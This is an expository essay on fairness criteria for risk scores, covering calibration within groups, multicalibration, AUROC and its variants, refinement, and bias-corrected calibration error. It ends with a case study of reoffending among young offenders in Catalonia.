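The hiring committee's verdict of "qualified" is badly miscalibrated, since it is correct for 84% of the men who receive it but only 27% of the women. But researchers who sent the committee identical applications under male and female names would find no bias, and Lippert-Rasmussen thinks most people would agree with them. If miscalibration is not unfair in hiring, it can be unfair in sentencing only if the two cases differ in a relevant way.

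He considers several differences that might matter and rejects them. A computer that reached the same verdicts as the committee on the same applicants would be no less fair. Punishment does harm whereas a job is a benefit, but a job can turn out badly without changing what fairness requires of the committee. It also seems irrelevant whether the employer is a private company or the state. He adds that if the committee gave every man five extra points, men who passed could still be more likely to be qualified than women who passed. Anyone who thinks miscalibration is unfair would then have to say that the procedure was biased against men, even though it gave them a bonus.

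Lippert-Rasmussen is confident that hiring and sentencing should meet the same standard, but less sure what that standard should be. He is inclined to say that miscalibration is unfair unless it reflects a difference in base rates. In a later version of the argument, *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), he allows that miscalibration with other causes may be a good indicator of unfairness.

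"The same evidential value" can mean equally strong evidence or equal final probabilities, and the committee's verdict has the same value for both sexes only in the first sense. A qualified applicant of either sex is nine times as likely to pass as an unqualified one, so passing multiplies the odds that an applicant is qualified by nine. For men, the odds rise from 180:320 to 162:32, and for women from 20:480 to 18:48. The final probabilities differ only because the starting odds differed.

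A verdict may be fair as long as it is equally strong evidence across groups, but a risk score is supposed to be the final probability. If a computer gave a score of 0.84 to every applicant who passed, an employer who believed it would be badly wrong about the women. Although the hiring case is therefore a good reason not to require calibration of verdicts and labels, it is a weak reason to drop calibration as a standard for risk scores.

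### Emily's score

All these arguments compare two groups chosen in advance. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that people belong to many groups at once. In her example, a tool's score of 8 is supposed to mean an 80% risk. The table gives the share of people scoring 8 who have the outcome. Each combination of race, age and sex contains the same number of people.

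| People with a score of 8 | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| All | 92.5% | 67.5% | 80% |

At a score of 8, the tool is calibrated by race, by age, and by race and age together, but not by sex. Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, has this score. Her risk is 80% given only her race or only her age, 67.5% given only her sex, and 70% given all three. Someone who says that calibration by race determines what her score means has to explain why race should take priority over the other facts about her.

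A single case belongs to many classes, the outcome has a different frequency in each, and something has to determine which frequency is the probability for that case. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn discussed it in the nineteenth century, and Hans Reichenbach named it. Barreñada and colleagues observed the same problem in medicine, where a patient has a different risk for each choice of predictors. Hu argues that it does not help to add that scores mean the same "on average", because one still has to say which group the average is for.

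If we use the narrowest group, as is natural, Emily's risk is 70%. Calibration by race then does nothing to settle what her score means, and another fact about her, such as a disability, could change the figure again. Calibration by race would settle what everyone's score means only if no other fact about a person mattered once their score and race were known. Hu adds that someone with a reliable method for finding the right group would not need calibration at all, because they could look up the risk in that group and ignore the score.

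Hu concludes that only a perfect predictor, one that gives a score of 1 to everyone who will have the outcome and 0 to everyone else, is calibrated in every group. If a model makes any mistakes, one can group together the people it was wrong about, and it will be miscalibrated for that group. For example, if 30 of 100 people with a score of 0.3 fall ill, those 30 form a group in which everyone has a score of 0.3 but the outcome rate is 100%.

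That proof sorts people by their outcomes, so nobody could identify its groups in advance. If groups can be defined only by the model's inputs, a model that gives everyone their true risk, P(Y=1 | X), is calibrated within all of them, because the people in any such group with a score of r have an average risk of r. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) calls this individual calibration and places it at one end of a range, with overall calibration at the other and calibration within groups in between. Giving everyone their true risk is much less demanding than perfect prediction, though still out of reach in practice. It also leaves Hu's question unanswered, because a different set of inputs would give Emily a different true risk.

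### Multicalibration

Computer scientists have tried to require calibration in a great many groups at once. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues (2017) call a model multicalibrated for a collection of groups, which can overlap, if it is approximately calibrated in every one of them. The definition allows one to set aside up to a share α of each group. Among the remaining members, the average true risk of the people with a given score must be within α of that score.

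The basic method is to find a group and a score where the model is off by more than α, move those people's scores by the size of the error, and repeat. Each correction brings the scores closer to the true risks on average, so the process must end. In Hu's example, if a score of 8 is read as a risk of 0.8, the largest error among groups defined by race, age or sex is by sex. Correcting it changes the women's scores to 0.675 and the men's to 0.925.

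This creates small errors elsewhere. White women and women of 20 now both have a score of 0.675 and a risk of 65%, while the figure for white women of 20 is still 70%. These errors are within the tolerance of 0.03, so the procedure stops here. Emily's risk still depends on which group is used, but the range has narrowed from 67.5%–80% to 65%–70%.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that a multicalibrated model exists for any collection of large groups, and that it need be only slightly more complex than a description of the groups. The guarantee covers only the groups in the collection, and they must be large because a small group has too few people to show whether its scores are right. Estimating a proportion to within five percentage points can take nearly 400 people. Ten yes-or-no traits give 1,024 combinations, so directly checking ten score bands in each would take about four million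 people, even if they were spread evenly.

The algorithms do not have to check every combination separately, but *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness for Skin Cancer* (2025) reports that methods with such guarantees typically require tens or even hundreds of thousands of samples. The paper instead recommends a test by Feng and colleagues that needs fewer samples and looks for miscalibration in any subgroup of a dataset, without a list of subgroups drawn up beforehand. If the test finds a miscalibrated subgroup, someone still has to correct the model.

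In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023) connected this work to the reference class problem. If two models disagree substantially about many people, the people they disagree about form groups in which at least one model must be miscalibrated. Data on those groups will show which model is wrong, and its owner can correct it. By repeating this, two parties who accept the same data can bring their models to near agreement about almost everyone.

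Hu grants that such methods can make predictions more accurate but denies that they give scores the same meaning for everyone. A model that makes errors is miscalibrated in some groups, and one of those groups may be somebody's correct reference class. That is true, but no estimate of probability meets this standard. Bringing two models into agreement removes the disagreements that the available data can settle, which is about as much as a doctor or judge can ask for. It does not show that either model has found Emily's one correct risk.

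Hu's objection is strongest when a score passes the calibration test, because calibration by race does not show that Emily's 8 means an 80% risk. Failing the test is more informative, because the gap by sex shows that anyone who knew Emily's sex could improve on her score. Hu allows that calibration may still be useful for detecting such problems, and that the objection may not trouble people who care about fairness to groups. Petersen and colleagues are among those people.

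But a guarantee for a group may be of little use to its members. Hu discusses an example by the philosopher Benjamin Eva, in which a model scores drivers' accident risk by credit rating alone, giving 4/80 for good credit and 8/80 for bad credit. Young drivers' risk is 3/80 whatever their credit. Old drivers' risk is 2/80 with good credit and 4/80 with bad credit. If the four classes are the same size, the model overestimates risk by 3/80 on average for young and old alike.

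Eva considers the model fair to both age groups, and if miscalibration is measured by average error, the model also meets the requirement that the groups be miscalibrated to similar degrees. Yet an old driver with good credit gets the same score as a young driver who is 50% riskier. As Hu says, it is little consolation to the old driver with good credit that the model underestimates the risk of old drivers with bad credit.

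Somebody therefore has to decide which groups count. Loi and Heitz limit the question to socially important groups, such as those defined by sex or religion, and exclude groups like people with even house numbers. Petersen and colleagues use groups that can overlap and that are defined by several traits at once. In their study of young offenders in Catalonia, they examined the 41 combinations of sex, age group, area of origin and province that had at least 100 people in the test data. A minimum size is hard to avoid, but it excludes the smallest groups, and the poorly calibrated groups in their depression study tended to be small.

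## Discriminative ability within groups

A lender can keep its scores calibrated in every group while ignoring most of what it knows about its applicants. Corbett-Davies and Goel, in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, imagine a bank that wants to avoid lending to Black people. Black and white applicants from the same zip code default about equally often, but Black applicants tend to live in zip codes where defaults are more common. The bank scores everyone by zip code alone and ignores income and credit history. People with the same score default at about the same rate whatever their race, so the scores are calibrated, and the bank can use them to justify turning down nearly every Black applicant. Some of those applicants would have been good customers, so the bank gives up profit to discriminate. This resembles redlining, the now illegal American practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood.

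A decision maker can also disadvantage a group by predicting its members' risks more finely than those of another group. In an example from *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants reoffend. The decision maker uses information such as prior arrests to sort Black defendants into classes with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but gives every white defendant a score of 20%. If the three classes hold 40%, 40% and 20% of the Black defendants, their average risk is 20%, as required. A judge who detains everyone with a risk above 30% will then jail a fifth of the Black defendants and none of the white ones, even though the scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for both groups.

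Petersen and colleagues' second requirement is that a model have similar discriminative ability in every group. Whether cases like these violate this requirement depends on what one measures and compares.

### Counting pairs

Petersen and colleagues use the AUROC as their main measure of discriminative ability. Suppose a model scores seven patients. The three who fall ill have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the four who stay well have scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. There are 3 × 4 = 12 ways to pair a patient who falls ill with one who stays well. The AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the patient who falls ill has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. The patient with 0.9 outscores all four healthy patients, the patient with 0.6 outscores three, and the ill patient with 0.4 outscores two and ties with one. The total is 4 + 3 + 2.5 = 9.5, so the AUROC is 9.5/12, or about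 0.79.

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of positives above the threshold against the share of negatives above it, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the proportion of points won in the pairs. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a third way to calculate the area in its proofs. This method sets the threshold at each positive's score in turn, averages the false positive rates, and subtracts that average from 1. In the example, the rates are 0, 0.25 and 0.375 (counting the tie as half), which average 0.21, so the area is 0.79.

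The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring all seven would leave it at 0.79. It does not depend directly on the base rate either. If each healthy patient had a twin with the same score, there would be 19 points from 24 pairs, which is still 0.79. This makes the AUROC attractive for comparing groups in which an outcome is not equally common. It also counts every mistake equally. McDermott and colleagues prove that swapping two neighbours who are in the wrong order raises the AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking.

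In the bail example, the AUROC is 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.50 for white defendants. Comparing the two values reveals the trick but not which group it harms. Black defendants have the more informative scores and are the ones who go to jail, whereas with loans, the bank would harm a group by having poor information about it.

The zip-code lender is harder to catch. Suppose 60% of applicants default in one zip code and 40% in another, the bank lends only to applicants whose risk of default is below 50%, and 100 people of each race apply.

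| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Live in the riskier zip code | 80, of whom 48 default | 20, of whom 12 default |
| Live in the safer zip code | 20, of whom 8 default | 80, of whom 32 default |
| AUROC | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The bank refuses 80 Black applicants, 32 of whom would have repaid, and only 20 white applicants. Its scores meet both of Petersen and colleagues' requirements because they are perfectly calibrated in both groups and separate good borrowers from bad ones equally poorly in each. An AUROC of 0.56 should make an auditor suspicious, but the standard compares discriminative ability only between the groups, not with what the bank could have achieved by using income and credit history. The example therefore shows why calibration is not enough, and that also requiring *similar* discriminative ability does not always solve the problem.

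### The Brier score in three parts

The Brier score, the average squared difference between score and outcome, seems to offer a way to measure everything at once. Meteorologists worked out how to split it into parts. Let w be the share of people who get a particular score r, let q be the share of those people who have the outcome, and let b be the base rate. Then, adding up over all the scores,

Brier score = Σ w(r − q)² − Σ w(q − b)² + b(1 − b).

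The first sum is called reliability, a somewhat confusing name because the sum measures miscalibration and its best value is zero. The second, resolution, grows as the outcome rates at different scores move away from the base rate. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on the base rate, so no model can change it.

In a group where half the people will have the outcome, a model that gives everyone a risk of 0.5 has no reliability penalty and no resolution, so its Brier score is 0.25. Another model gives 0.51 to everyone who will have the outcome and 0.49 to everyone else. It ranks people perfectly, and its resolution is 0.25, the maximum. But its reliability penalty is 0.49², or about 0.24, and so is its Brier score. The two scores are almost the same, even though only the second model can distinguish between people. This is why Petersen and colleagues will not use the Brier score as a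 pure measure of reliability or resolution.

They could have discarded the Brier score and still used the terms it decomposes into. Their calibration measure estimates the square root of the reliability term. Resolution is a less convenient measure of discriminative ability, because it cannot exceed the uncertainty term. A perfect model has a resolution of 0.09 in a group with a base rate of 10% and 0.24 in a group with a base rate of 40%, but its AUROC is 1 in both. Dividing resolution by uncertainty would make the maximum 1 in every group. For a calibrated score, the result is the average score of the positives minus the average score of the negatives.

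### Refinement

The statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg gave a more general reason to want something beyond calibration. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, consider two weather forecasters, A and B, who are both calibrated. A is "at least as refined" as B if somebody who hears only A's forecasts could imitate B's with the help of a random device. Write v_A(x) for how often A forecasts x, and h(y|x) for the chance that the imitator, on hearing x, announces y. The imitation succeeds if, for every y,

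Σ h(y|x) v_A(x) = v_B(y) and Σ h(y|x) x v_A(x) = y v_B(y),

where both sums run over A's forecasts x. The first equation makes the imitator announce each forecast as often as B does, and the second keeps the announcements calibrated.

The three-level bail score is more refined than a score of 20% for everybody, because anyone who has the three-level score can reproduce the constant one by always saying "20%". Someone who has only the constant score can't reconstruct the three-level one, because randomizing does not reveal who has prior arrests. The most refined forecaster always correctly says 0 or 1, and the least refined always gives the base rate.

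DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, explains why a person choosing between hearing A and hearing B should prefer A, the more refined forecaster, whatever the decision and the stakes. Someone who hears A can always imitate B and act on the result, so they can do at least as well on average as someone who hears B. Often they can do better by using A's forecasts directly. A judge with a threshold of 30% gains from the three-level bail score, but a judge with a threshold of 50% doesn't, because they detain nobody under either score.

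This is probably the best support available for Petersen and colleagues' second requirement, though they mention refinement only as one of several names for a closely related property. It connects the quality of a score to decisions without requiring anyone to know which decision the score will be used for. That connection would have mattered to DeGroot, who thought that putting numbers on uncertainty was "in itself a sterile exercise" unless somebody was going to act on them.

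But many pairs of forecasters cannot be ranked this way. For example, two calibrated scores might each be used for a group of 100 people with a base rate of 50%. The first gives 20 people a risk of 100% and the other 80 a risk of 37.5%. The second gives 20 people a risk of 0% and the other 80 a risk of 62.5%. Both have an AUROC of 0.70 and the same Brier score, but neither is more refined than the other. If surgeons perform a dangerous operation only when the risk is above 90%, the first score identifies 20 patients for it and the second identifies none. If an unpleasant treatment is worth having at any risk above 10%, only the second score identifies people who can be spared it.

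A model that gave these scores to two different groups would satisfy both of Petersen and colleagues' requirements exactly, but for either decision it would be useful to only one group. A more refined score never has a lower AUROC than a less refined one for the same people, but equal AUROCs do not show that two scores are equally useful. The AUROC can rank any two scores, but it has to treat some very different scores as equal. The Brier score and other strictly proper rules have the same problem. DeGroot and Fienberg proved that every such rule splits into a calibration part and a refinement part, and different rules can disagree about which forecaster is better when refinement does not rank them.

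Their forecasters are also predicting the same weather. Comparing groups means comparing predictions about different people, often with different base rates, and the equations cannot hold between two calibrated scores with different averages. Using refinement to argue for equality between groups therefore takes a further step. The theorem implies that each group would be better off with a more refined score, but not that two groups should have equally good scores.

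### How independent the two properties are

Petersen and colleagues call calibration and discriminative ability "fully orthogonal", meaning that neither constrains the other. This is nearly right for the measures, because rescaling a score can change its calibration without changing its AUROC, and a calibrated score can have any AUROC from 0.5 to 1.

Recalibration can, however, shift the AUROC slightly when it gives the same score to people whose original scores differed. Isotonic regression, which Petersen and colleagues used for their depression model, often creates such ties, although it never reverses the order of two people.

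The independence is only partial once a score is calibrated. Let f(r) be the distribution of scores in a group with base rate b. Because a share r of the people with score r are positives, the scores of positives follow the distribution r f(r)/b, and the scores of negatives follow (1 − r) f(r)/(1 − b). These two distributions alone determine the AUROC. The discriminative ability of a calibrated model therefore depends on how its scores are spread out. The AUROC is near 0.5 if they all lie close to the base rate, and high if they lie near 0 and 1. In the depression study, groups with higher AUROCs tended to receive more extreme scores.

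Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that the choice of outcome and inputs fixes the distribution of true risk, and therefore the AUROC of a model that closely estimates those risks. A developer with such a model cannot improve the AUROC for the worse-served group by adjusting the algorithm. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore expect AUROCs to differ between groups. They include equal AUROC among the fairness criteria they criticise, although they allow in a footnote that AUROC is a reasonable, if imperfect, summary of predictive performance.

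A developer can easily lower the AUROC of a well-served group. Corbett-Davies and Goel tried this with arrest data from Broward County, the source of the COMPAS dispute. Their model for violent reoffending had an AUROC of 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, but a much higher false positive rate for Black defendants at a threshold of 25%. They merged larger and larger sets of low-risk and high-risk Black defendants and gave everyone in a set its average risk, which preserves calibration. By the time the false positive rates matched, the AUROC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57. The defendants still selected by the threshold were there through bad luck rather than because they were the riskiest. Comparing AUROCs would have immediately exposed this problem, which calibration and false positive rates alone did not show.

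### Two groups with different base rates

Petersen and colleagues use a figure to show that a model can meet both requirements even when base rates differ. The following example is a version of that figure. In group A, the true risk r lies between 0 and 1 with density 2r, so high risks are common. In group B, the density is 2(1 − r), so low risks are common. The model's prediction for each person equals their true risk.

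In group A, scores have density 3r² among positives and 6r(1 − r) among negatives. The share of negatives with scores below r is 3r² − 2r³, so the AUROC is the integral of 3r²(3r² − 2r³) from 0 to 1, which is 9/5 − 1, or 0.80. Group B is group A with the outcomes swapped, so its AUROC is the same.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Brier score | 1/6 | 1/6 |
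| Resolution | 1/18 | 1/18 |
| Average score of positives | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Average score of negatives | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The last two rows show that the model violates separation, which requires people with the same outcome to have the same distribution of scores in every group. Separation can seem like a good way to define similar discriminative ability because it guarantees that the groups have identical ROC curves, and therefore identical AUROCs. Other researchers have proposed it as a fairness criterion for risk scores.

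Petersen and colleagues reject separation for two reasons. When base rates differ, a score that is calibrated within groups cannot satisfy separation, and they regard calibration as central to risk modelling. They also object that separation penalises models that do what a risk model should. In the example, people with the same true risk get the same score in either group. Positives in group B score lower on average because more of them had a low true risk, such as 20% or 30%. A developer would have to move scores away from the true risks to give them the same scores as the positives in group A.

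The second reason also counts against Petersen and colleagues' own requirement. A model that relies on a blood test that is more informative for one group also gives every patient their true risk, yet it fails the requirement of similar discriminative ability. Petersen and colleagues therefore need another way to distinguish their requirement from separation. The best may be that better information can fix the blood-test case. A second test for the worse-served group could bring the AUROCs together while every score remained a true risk. When base rates differ between groups, no such improvement can achieve separation unless the model becomes perfect.

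The areas under the two groups' ROC curves are equal, but the curves have different shapes. Petersen and colleagues describe the curves in their figure as identical, but with the densities used here they are mirror images that cross. At a false positive rate of 12.5%, the true positive rate is 53% in group A and 50% in group B. At a false positive rate of 50%, it is 87.5% in A and 89% in B. Nobody would call the model unfair because of such small gaps, but they mean that the score discriminates equally well in both groups only on average over all thresholds.

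### Rare outcomes and narrow ranges

An AUROC can be high for a rare outcome even when most of the people a model selects will never have it. Suppose 80% of positives and 10% of negatives score above a threshold. With a base rate of 20%, two thirds of the people above the threshold are positives. With a base rate of 1%, only 7% are, although the ROC curve is the same. Researchers studying rare outcomes therefore often use precision (the positive predictive value) and recall (the share of positives above the threshold). They plot one against the other and report the area under that curve.

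This area is unsuitable for comparing groups, because it depends heavily on the base rate. Even a random selection has a precision equal to the base rate. Flach and Kull (2015), in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, proposed rescaling both quantities so that 0 is the value a classifier must beat to improve on selecting everybody and 1 is perfect. With base rate b, their definitions are equivalent to

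precision gain = 1 − (false positive rate)/(true positive rate),

recall gain = 1 − [b/(1 − b)] × (false negative rate)/(true positive rate),

where the true positive rate is the same thing as recall. Petersen and colleagues use the area under the resulting curve instead of the AUROC when outcomes are rare, on the ground that it is properly normalised for comparisons between groups with different base rates.

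The formulas show that the normalisation is incomplete. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, points out that recall gain depends on the base rate, although precision gain does not. In the two-group example, the area is about 0.49 for group A and 0.70 for group B, although the AUROCs are equal. This gap comes from the base rates rather than the small difference in the shape of the curves, since group A's area would be about 0.72 if it had the same ROC curve but group B's base rate. Outcomes in this example are not rare, but the formula contains the same term at every base rate. An auditor who used this measure could therefore mistake a difference in how common a disease is for a difference in how well the model works.

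The common claim that the ordinary precision-recall area is better than the AUROC when outcomes are rare is also doubtful. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers for this claim and found that writers often made it without a citation or attributed it to papers that do not argue for it. They proved that the precision-recall area increases more when mistakes are corrected among high scores than among low ones. If one group's base rate is low enough, the corrections that increase the area most are all in the other group. In simulations with base rates of 5% and 1%, choosing changes to a model by the precision-recall area favoured the group with the higher rate, and in the more realistic version it made the ranking worse for the other group. Choosing changes by the AUROC improved the ranking for both groups. Results on four real datasets were mixed when the groups had similar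 base rates, but followed the predicted pattern when the rates were further apart. These findings concern the ordinary area and not the rescaled one, but they weaken the advice that led Petersen and colleagues to look for an alternative to the AUROC.

When only a narrow range of thresholds matters, another option is a partial AUROC, which covers only part of the curve. But the same range of false positive rates can correspond to different ranges of scores in each group. In the two-group example, false positive rates up to 12.5% correspond to thresholds above 0.78 in group A and above 0.50 in group B. A partial AUROC over that range would compare how the model ranks very high-risk people in group A with how it ranks medium-risk and high-risk people in group B, which is not what a clinic with a single threshold needs to know.

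*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends the AUROC and calls both the partial AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve "inadvisable", on the grounds that they try to go beyond a statistical assessment but violate the principles of decision analysis. To judge decisions, it recommends net benefit, which weighs true positives against false positives at a given threshold. Using net benefit seems more honest, because someone who knows which thresholds matter is already considering the decision and might as well consider its consequences.

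### Pairs from different groups

All these measures compare people with others in their own group. In *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, Kallus and Zhou argue that this can miss disparities in how a score ranks people across groups. Their cross-group AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive from one group gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative from the other. Any two groups have two such probabilities, depending on which group the positive comes from, and Kallus and Zhou examine the difference between them.

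A model trained on the COMPAS data predicted who would *not* reoffend, so a high score was good for the defendant. The AUROC within each group was 0.74 for Black defendants and 0.70 for white ones, which if anything favours the Black defendants. But Black defendants who did not reoffend outscored white defendants who reoffended violently in only 60% of pairs, while white defendants who did not reoffend outscored Black defendants who reoffended violently in 81%. Such a gap can appear even when the within-group AUROCs are equal. In data from the Framingham heart study, the AUROC was 0.77 for both sexes, but men who developed heart disease outranked healthy women in 80% of pairs, and women who developed it outranked healthy men in 74%.

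The two-group example shows how much of such a gap can come from base rates alone. Every score in it is the person's true risk, yet a positive from group A outranks a negative from group B in 95% of pairs, while the reverse comparison, a positive from group B against a negative from group A, gives 50%, the same as chance. Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that when base rates differ, treating the gap as a wrong assumes that randomly chosen people with a given outcome should face similar chances of misranking in every group, regardless of how common that outcome is.

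Kallus and Zhou also show that rescaling one group's scores can remove most of the gap. On the COMPAS data, this brought the cross-group figures to 0.72 in both directions, while the AUROC for everyone together fell only from 0.74 to 0.73. The within-group AUROCs do not change, because the rescaling preserves the order within each group. However, rescaling can make calibration much worse. In the two-group example, every score already equals the true risk, so any rescaling would make some of them wrong. Kallus and Zhou present their measure mainly as a diagnostic tool. It is most relevant where people from both groups compete for the same places, as in a queue for treatment, where a patient loses a place to whoever ranks higher, regardless of group.

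## Measuring both properties in groups of different sizes

The examples so far have treated calibration and discriminative ability as known, but an auditor has to estimate them from a test set, which consists of people with known outcomes whose data the developers did not use to build the model. Test sets usually contain far more people from some groups than others, and the standard way of measuring calibration makes the model look worse calibrated for small groups than it is.

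### Three demands on a metric

Petersen and colleagues set three requirements for any metric used to compare groups. A measure of calibration should not depend on discriminative ability, nor should a measure of discriminative ability depend on calibration. The metric's expected value should not depend on the number of people in the test set. The metric should also allow meaningful comparisons between groups with different base rates.

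As the previous section explained, the AUROC meets the first demand and mostly meets the third. It also meets the second, because estimates from small groups are noisy but not too high or too low on average.

Calibration error is harder to compare across groups with different base rates. Suppose a model overestimates everyone's risk by a fifth. In a group where everyone's risk is 5%, the scores are 6%, an error of one percentage point. Where everyone's risk is 50%, the scores are 60%, an error of ten points. A measure in percentage points, like the one Petersen and colleagues use, makes the model look ten times worse for the second group, although it exaggerates both groups' risks in the same proportion. They ask only that a metric be largely independent of base rates, and someone still has to decide whether percentage points or proportions matter more.

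### Why small groups look badly calibrated

Few people have exactly the same score, so auditors sort people into bins, such as everyone with a score between 0.4 and 0.5. In each bin they compare the average score with the share of people who have the outcome. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more people. The most common version, called the expected calibration error, uses 15 bins of equal width and ignores the sign of each gap.

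Because the measure ignores the sign of each bin's error, chance errors in different bins add up instead of cancelling out. If a bin holds ten people who each have a score of 0.5 and a true risk of 0.5, the model is right about them, but exactly five will have the outcome only about a quarter of the time. The average gap between the score and the share of people who have the outcome is 0.12, compared with 0.013 in a bin of a thousand people.

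Chance also inflates the calibration error measured across all bins. In a bin of n people with risk r, it adds r(1 − r)/n to the expected squared gap. The bin's weight is n/N, where N is the size of the group, so chance in that bin adds r(1 − r)/N to the total, however many people the bin contains. The total added by chance therefore grows with the number of bins and shrinks with the size of the group. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, r(1 − r) averages 1/6, and B bins give a squared error of about B/(6N). The table shows the square root of this for a model with no calibration error.

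| People in the group | Apparent error with 5 bins | Apparent error with 15 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

A hospital that tested this model on 10,000 patients from one group and 100 from another would conclude that it was far worse calibrated for the smaller group. A small sample inflates the measured error most when the model is well calibrated. For a poorly calibrated model, where the true risk is the square of the score, the true error is 0.18, and a test on 100 people with 15 bins would give about 0.23.

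Calibration measures that don't use bins can also be biased upward. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) finds this bias in the integrated calibration index, which averages the distance between the scores and a smooth curve fitted to the outcomes. The paper calls the cause "folding", because taking absolute values folds negative errors onto the positive side. It warns that raw gaps between subgroups mix differences in calibration with differences in sample size, and that the bias can obscure legitimate concerns about groups that were under-represented when the model was developed. Such groups may really be badly calibrated, but they are also more likely to look that way by chance.

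### The correction, step by step

Petersen and colleagues combine two existing methods to reduce this bias. They first sort people into bins. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) found in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* that bins with equal numbers of people give less biased results than bins of equal width. Scores often cluster, so when bins have equal width, most people can fall into one bin while others are nearly empty.

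The next step is to subtract the error that chance would be expected to produce. The formula comes from meteorology, and Petersen and colleagues take it from Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*. For a bin of n people with average score s, of whom a share y have the outcome, the corrected squared error is

(s − y)² − y(1 − y)/(n − 1).

Suppose a bin's average score is 0.5 and six of its ten people have the outcome. The squared gap is 0.01, but the correction is 0.24/9, or 0.027, so the bin contributes −0.017. Chance usually produces a larger gap than this among ten people. If 600 of 1,000 people have the outcome, the squared gap is still 0.01, but the correction is 0.0002, so nearly all of the squared gap remains. The auditor averages the corrected values over all the bins, weighted by size, and takes the square root. Kumar and colleagues proved that with this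 correction, the number of people needed to estimate the error grows with the square root of the number of bins rather than with the number itself.

The average can be negative, in which case it has no real square root. Reporting zero in such cases is reasonable, but it brings back a little of the upward bias.

The auditor also has to choose the number of bins. Too few will hide real errors, because scores that are too high in one part of a bin can offset scores that are too low in another. When Kumar and colleagues tested a recalibrated image classifier, they measured an error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but found with finer bins that it was at least twice as large. Too many bins leave few people in each. Roelofs and colleagues therefore start with two bins, add more until the share of people with the outcome no longer rises from each bin to the next, and use the last number for which it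 did. They argue that this share should rise with the score for a model trained in the usual way, so a dip is probably noise. Petersen and colleagues use a faster search for this number and require at least ten people in every bin.

Finally, they measure uncertainty with the bootstrap. They draw N people at random with replacement from the N test subjects in a group, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and calculate the metric. They repeat this 200 times and report the median of the results, with the middle 95% as the interval. They do the same for the AUROC.

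### How well the correction works

Petersen and colleagues tested their measure on simulated data. They drew scores evenly between 0 and 1 and set each person's true risk equal to the score in one case and to its square in the other. They drew outcomes at random, measured the calibration error in several ways, and repeated the experiment 100 times for each sample size. The standard measures with 15 bins were strongly biased, especially in small samples and when the model was well calibrated. The subtraction and the bin search each helped, and using both worked better than any alternative.

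The test was easier because in both simulated cases the share of people with the outcome rises with the score, as the bin search assumes. The argument for that assumption concerns the population on which developers trained the model, and the assumption may not hold in a small subgroup. For example, half of a group might score 0.3 and half 0.7, while 60% of the low scorers and 40% of the high scorers have the outcome. Every score would then be wrong by 0.3. With two bins, the outcome rate would fall as the score rises, so the search that Roelofs and colleagues describe would return to a single bin. The average score in that bin would be 0.5 and half the people in it would have the outcome, so the measured error would be zero.

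The AUROC in this group is 0.40, worse than guessing, so an auditor who looked at both figures would see that something was wrong. But the calibration measure fails here because the model ranks people badly, and Petersen and colleagues wanted to avoid this kind of dependence. A milder version of the problem is probably more common. When a model separates people poorly, the true curve is nearly flat and a little noise will make it dip, so the search tends to stop at fewer bins and miss more of the error.

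The bootstrap causes another problem, which the simulation did not examine. It treats the test set as the whole population, so it counts a gap that arose by chance as real. In the bin where six of ten people have the outcome, the corrected squared error is −0.017. Its average over resampled versions of the bin is +0.010, the same as the original bin's uncorrected value. The correction removes the noise that resampling adds but not the noise already in the data. By reporting the median of the resampled values, Petersen and colleagues therefore probably bring back some of the bias that the correction removed. They could have avoided this by reporting the estimate from the original test set and using the bootstrap only to measure its uncertainty.

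A corrected measure also does not show whether a model is miscalibrated. *T-Cal* (2022) applied the formula from Kumar and colleagues to several image classifiers and ran formal tests of calibration on the same models. The corrected errors were typically very small and had no clear relation to the test results. Roelofs and colleagues estimated how much data a test needs to keep its false alarm rate at 5%. Even with their own measure, the test needs more than 10,000 people to detect an error of 2 percentage points, and with fewer than 500 people it reliably detects only errors above 10 points.

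### Young offenders in Catalonia

Petersen and colleagues' first case study used public data from the Catalan justice department on 4,652 young people who had completed an educational programme after a conviction. The outcome was reoffending within five years, and 34% reoffended. The inputs included age, sex, area of origin, province, number of earlier criminal records and type of crime. The researchers used 70% of the data to train a model built from many decision trees, 10% to calibrate it and 20%, or about 930 people, to test it.

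Overall, the AUROC was above 0.7 and the calibration error was below 0.05, which the researchers considered reasonable given how little information the model had. For the 41 groups, each with at least 100 people, the intervals were so wide that the researchers judged it nearly impossible to say anything reliable about the model's fairness.

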